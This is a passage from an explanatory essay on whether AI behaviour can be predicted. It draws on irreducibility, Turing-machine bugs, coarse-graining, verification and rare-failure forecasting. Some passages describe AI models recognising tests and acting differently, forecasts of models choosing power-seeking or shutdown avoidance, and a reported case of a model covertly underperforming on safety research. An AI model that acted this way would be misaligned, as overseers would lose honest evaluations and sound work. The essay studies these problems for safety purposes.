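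The forecast is exact only if everything that affects the output is the same. The copy needs the same parameters and the same input, including any hidden instructions and attached documents. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the copy also needs the same random numbers. Even then, tiny rounding differences between computers can change which token is chosen when the choice is close, and one different token can change everything after it. If the AI is an agent that searches the web or runs programs, the copy must also get the same results.

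Developers can often avoid these difficulties for a single action. Suppose an agent writes a command to pay an invoice, and the software holds the command until an employee approves it. The employee doesn't need to run a copy of the agent or predict what it will do, because the agent has already decided and the money hasn't moved. But she still has to be able to recognize a bad payment.

Running a copy first is much less informative over weeks of use, mainly because nobody knows the future inputs. Sah's Gemma model has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which allows around 10⁵⁴ different ten-token inputs. Nearly all are gibberish, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. Park adds that testers can't create some situations at all, such as a world in which someone has broken RSA encryption, a widely used method of protecting data.

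The AI's own actions also affect its later inputs. If the copy sends an email in a simulation, it gets a simulated reply. The real recipient may answer the original differently, and from then on the two have different inputs. Developers could let the copy write to real people, but the test could then cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Commenters on Park's post raised this danger, and he suggested containment like that used in laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. Stricter containment makes the test safer but usually makes the copy's surroundings less realistic.

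A test also has to end. Wolfram describes a short expression in a minimal programming language that shows no sign of stopping after 100,000 steps but stops after 137,356,329. Similarly, an agent that behaves well for an hour may do something new in its second week.

Finally, an AI may behave differently because it recognizes the test. OpenAI found more signs that its GPT-6.2 Astra model knew when it was being evaluated, according to the model's November 2026 system card, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). An exact copy given the same input as in real use could not tell the two situations apart, because they would be identical to it. But testers rarely know the real inputs in advance, and the AI may recognize the ones they invent as a test. One commenter asked how an experiment could show that a model was deceptive without giving it a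 real opportunity to act on the deception. Park's proposal to run the AI safely does not adequately address this problem, which is a reason to study the AI's internals as well.

### Sixty-three correct answers

Even when a program can't recognize a test, a long series of correct answers may prove little. Wolfram illustrates this with Turing machines that seem to add 1 to a number n. He writes n on the tape in binary, runs the machine, and reads the result when the head moves to the right of its starting point.

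To add 1 in binary, a machine has to turn the 1s at the right-hand end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. One machine with three internal states does this correctly for every number from 0 to 6 but fails at 7. Given 111, which is 7 in binary, it produces 1001 (9) instead of 1000 (8). Its head moves left to carry the 1, then writes a wrong digit on the way back, when it should change nothing.

Another machine, with four states, computes n + 1 correctly for every number from 0 to 62. At 63, which is 111111 in binary, it should produce 1000000, or 64, but produces 1001000, or 72. A tester who tried the numbers in order would have seen 63 correct answers before the first failure, and might easily have mistaken the machine for one of the more than nine million four-state machines that really do compute n + 1.

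Wolfram traces such surprises to computational irreducibility, but the first machine is a poor example of it. The machine goes wrong exactly when the binary form of the number ends in 111, so anyone who knows this rule can predict every failure without running it. Even a program with predictable failures can pass many tests, so the lesson about testing applies beyond irreducible programs.

How the tester chooses the inputs matters a great deal. The first machine fails on one number in eight, so twenty numbers drawn at random from a large range would miss the fault only about 7% of the time. Random tests can estimate how often a program fails on inputs like those in the sample, but Wolfram points out that a fault can be as rare as one can imagine.

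Knowing how the machines work helps even more. Among the four-state machines that almost compute n + 1, failures are most likely at numbers whose binary digits are all 1s, where the machine has to carry furthest. A tester who understood carrying would try 7, 15, 31 and 63 early and catch both faults within four tests. This counts against Park's preference for running the system over studying its internals, since testers can use even partial knowledge of a mechanism to choose what to test. For large language models, researchers have only fragments of this knowledge.

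## Whether partial prediction is enough for safety

The main objection to Yampolskiy's argument is that safety doesn't require predicting every action. A bank that lets an AI answer customers' emails needs to know that the AI won't send one customer's records to another, or will do so rarely enough for the bank to accept the risk. It doesn't need to predict each sentence the AI writes. Neither Yampolskiy's proof nor irreducibility rules out such limited predictions. The harder question is whether people can predict the features of an AI's behavior that matter for harm.

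### Large-scale features

Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tried the same approach on cellular automata, including some that may be irreducible. Their method, coarse-graining, describes a system by its large-scale features and ignores small-scale detail. They divide the row of cells into blocks of N and replace each block with one cell, whose color depends on the block in a fixed way. The attempt succeeds if the coarse row follows a rule of its own, so that for any starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining gives exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and running the coarse rule for one step.

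Rule 146 is an example. A cell becomes black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. The patterns look random, and nobody knows a shortcut for them. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and treat each block as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three cells are black. Trying the possibilities shows that three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells in the row above. Three steps back, a black block must have been nine black cells, or three black blocks side by side. So a coarse cell is black exactly when the three coarse cells above it were black, which is rule 128.

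Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut. A given block in row 3,000 of rule 146 is all black exactly when the 6,003 cells centered above it in row 0 are all black, so one can check those cells instead of running rule 146, which would take about nine million cell updates.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. They did find one for rule 110, which is universal. They grouped its cells into blocks of five and made a coarse cell black only if its block read 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the coarse row is white from the first step on. They call this result trivial, but it shows that people can prove that even a universal system will never do a particular thing.

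Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later tried blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules that had resisted coarse-graining. They considered only coarse rules among the 256 elementary ones. A 2015 search by Witold Dzwinel and Krzysztof Magiera did not fix the coarse rule in advance. According to Hudcová and Mikolov (2021), in *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata*, it found coarse-grainings for all but rules 30 and 45 and their negations. Nobody has proved that these remaining rules have no coarse-graining at any block size. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that the probability of finding a coarse-graining approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

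In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the coarse-graining results to argue that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. If irreducibility is defined by how computation grows, it guarantees unpredictability only as the process becomes indefinitely long, and good approximations are still possible. Scientists never predict everything with perfect precision, so they score forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident forecasts that are always wrong. A weather forecaster who is right on six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she always states 60% confidence, and a worse 0.66 if she always states 90%.

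This is a good answer to anyone who infers from irreducibility that forecasting is hopeless, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes. A forecaster who says with certainty every day for 10,000 days that no disaster will happen, and is wrong once, gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0002.

Coarse-graining has a similar weakness, because the predictable features may have nothing to do with harm. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any feature that turned out to follow a rule, but safety researchers have to start from the feature they care about. Even a successful coarse-graining can be uninformative, as with rule 146. In a random starting row, nine neighboring cells have only a 1 in 512 chance of all being black, so the coarse picture turns white almost immediately while the underlying pattern stays disordered.

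Sometimes people need to predict only large-scale features. Rule 184 is a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, and Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grain it by counting the cars in each pair of cells. The coarse-grained model shows traffic jams, flowing traffic and empty road, which is what a road planner needs, but it can't predict when a particular driver will get home. Some harms from AI, such as a general decline in the quality of medical advice, would be large-scale features like traffic jams, but the leak of one password is a single event, more like one driver's trip home.

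### Proved properties

A proof can cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps. When the process is irreducible, the proof uses one of Wolfram's pockets of reducibility. His essay on bugs contains two such proofs.

The Turing machines that failed to compute n + 1 at 7 and at 63 have relatives that never fail. Seventeen machines with only two states compute n + 1 correctly for every n. To prove this, Wolfram uses the fact that every binary number ends in a 0 followed by some number m of 1s, where m can be zero and a number like 111 gets an extra 0 in front. Adding 1 turns that ending into a 1 followed by m 0s. He writes the machine's rules as equations about the tape and has a theorem-proving program derive two results:

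- The machine gives the right ending when m = 0.
- If it gives the right ending for a run of m 1s, it also does so for a run of m + 1.

By mathematical induction the machine is then correct for every m, and so for every number.

This machine's behavior is simple. Wolfram's other example is more impressive because the process looks complicated. A cellular automaton with three colors starts from a block of n colored cells and should end with a block of 2n. Along the way it produces an intricate pattern, which takes roughly 9n steps to settle, and the exact number fluctuates in a way that looks random. Yet Wolfram can show that the automaton always ends with 2n cells. The pattern has a white edge that either stays where it is or moves left, so the pattern can't spread past it. Inside the edge only two colors occur, and they follow rule 122. The edge could stop for good only if the pattern inside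 died out, and under rule 122 it never does. The edge therefore keeps moving left into the pattern until everything settles.

The proof guarantees the result without showing how long the process takes to settle or what most of the cells do along the way. Safety needs this kind of knowledge, but a pocket of reducibility is useful only if it happens to contain the property one wants. Wolfram found the proof by noticing the edge in pictures of the process. He has no proof for another automaton that looks much the same, although it has doubled every input he tried up to 100,000.

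For AI, it is also hard to state the property to be proved. "Causes no harm" is harder to define exactly than "computes n + 1" because it depends on what people want, on facts about the world and on what happens long after the AI has acted. Better theorem provers won't remove this difficulty. Wolfram obtained a proof for one of his machines from a language model working with a proof assistant, but he had to tell the model what to prove.

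Size is the other obstacle. Take a tiny neural network that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. A quick method bounds each ReLU unit separately. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 1, which is too weak to prove the claim. An exact method considers which units are active. When x is at most 0.5, the second unit gives 0, so the output is x. When x is larger, the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, which proves the claim.

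Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of these cases by using quick bounds wherever the bounds are good enough. They can prove, for example, that no sufficiently small change to a given photograph will alter how a network classifies it. This is far from a proof about everything a large language model might write. Guarantees are hard to get even for the narrower task of estimating how often a network produces a rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a recent method whose guarantees apply to networks with random parameters and inputs that follow a known formula. For trained language models, the paper relies on sampling.

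Developers can avoid part of this problem by proving properties of the ordinary software that surrounds a model. If a payment program rejects every transfer above $1,000, whatever the model writes, engineers can verify that limit without analyzing the network. They would still have to consider whether many small transfers could do the same damage. The limit would also do little to stop a model from persuading an employee to make the transfer.

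### Goals and outcomes

A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. If the beginner guesses each move correctly 20% of the time, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in 10²⁸. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being unsure of a smarter agent's exact actions while being confident of their result.

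This confidence comes from knowing that the program is built to win and is good enough to find a way, even if we don't know which way. It doesn't require a shortcut through the program's search. Yampolskiy accepts predictions of this kind and gives one himself in his Deep Blue example.

The beginner knows the program's goal because its programmers wrote it down, but developers of trained systems have to infer the goal from behavior. That inference can fail, as with the robot that learned to seek red floors instead of the red square. If developers get the goal wrong, the system's competence makes their forecast worse, because they will confidently expect one outcome while the system efficiently produces another.

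Even someone who knows an AI's goal can predict little about the side effects, because those depend on how the AI reaches the goal. It is safe to bet that the chess program will win, but not that it will win without losing its queen, because the program will give up the queen if that leads to checkmate. A company that tells an AI to cut its delivery costs may be right to expect lower costs, but the savings could come from better routes or from drivers skipping their breaks.

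A more capable system is more likely to reach its goal, so the outcome is easier to predict, but it also has more routes to choose from, so its route and the side effects are harder to predict. Developers can revise the goal to account for the side effects they foresee, or forbid certain routes. Neither measure covers the side effects and routes they don't foresee, which is where a more capable system is most likely to surprise them.

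### Failure rates

Developers who can't rule out a failure can try to measure how often it happens. Suppose a system passes a million independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^1,000,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about that. In 100 million similar uses, a rate of 3 in a million would still produce about 300 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in 100 million, testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

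*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each question leads to a bad answer, which gives more information per test than recording only whether it did. Many questions that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a bad answer, and the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows.

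In an invented example, the most dangerous question in a hundred has a 10⁻⁸ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the most dangerous question in 10,000 will get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten. The method plots the ten highest scores in the test set on a scale where this pattern is a straight line, fits a line to them, and extends it to larger numbers of questions.

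The team, mostly from Anthropic, tried this on questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. In another experiment, they varied a model's instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was only 0.05, but the questions were multiple-choice and may reveal little about how models behave in real work.

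Asking a model each question only once can also miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once in its most predictable mode. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To avoid drawing so many, they built a deliberately unsafe version of each model, sampled from it, and corrected for how much more likely that version was to give each answer. If 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, the estimated rate for the original model is (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the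 time.

They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. This matters because all these estimates assume that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the 2025 forecast to real user messages marked as toxic and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Rare kinds of input are one cause of such errors. If one message in a hundred million sets off a failure, a test set of a million will probably contain no such message, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. No forecaster can extrapolate from a test set to a kind of input that the model handles quite differently from everything in that set.

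Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores on a large set of inputs match the forecast from a small set. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and it lowered the worst risks about as much as training against them directly. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement was only about a factor of three. These are early results on small models, but they suggest that developers can train for predictability, a possibility that Wolfram's picture of lumps of irreducible computation leaves out.

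All of this assumes that someone knows which failure to count. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers framed the work as safety research and about 16% when they framed it as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. Broad tendencies, and not only rare actions, can therefore come as a surprise. A million tests with only one framing would have measured the model's success rate very precisely without revealing the gap.
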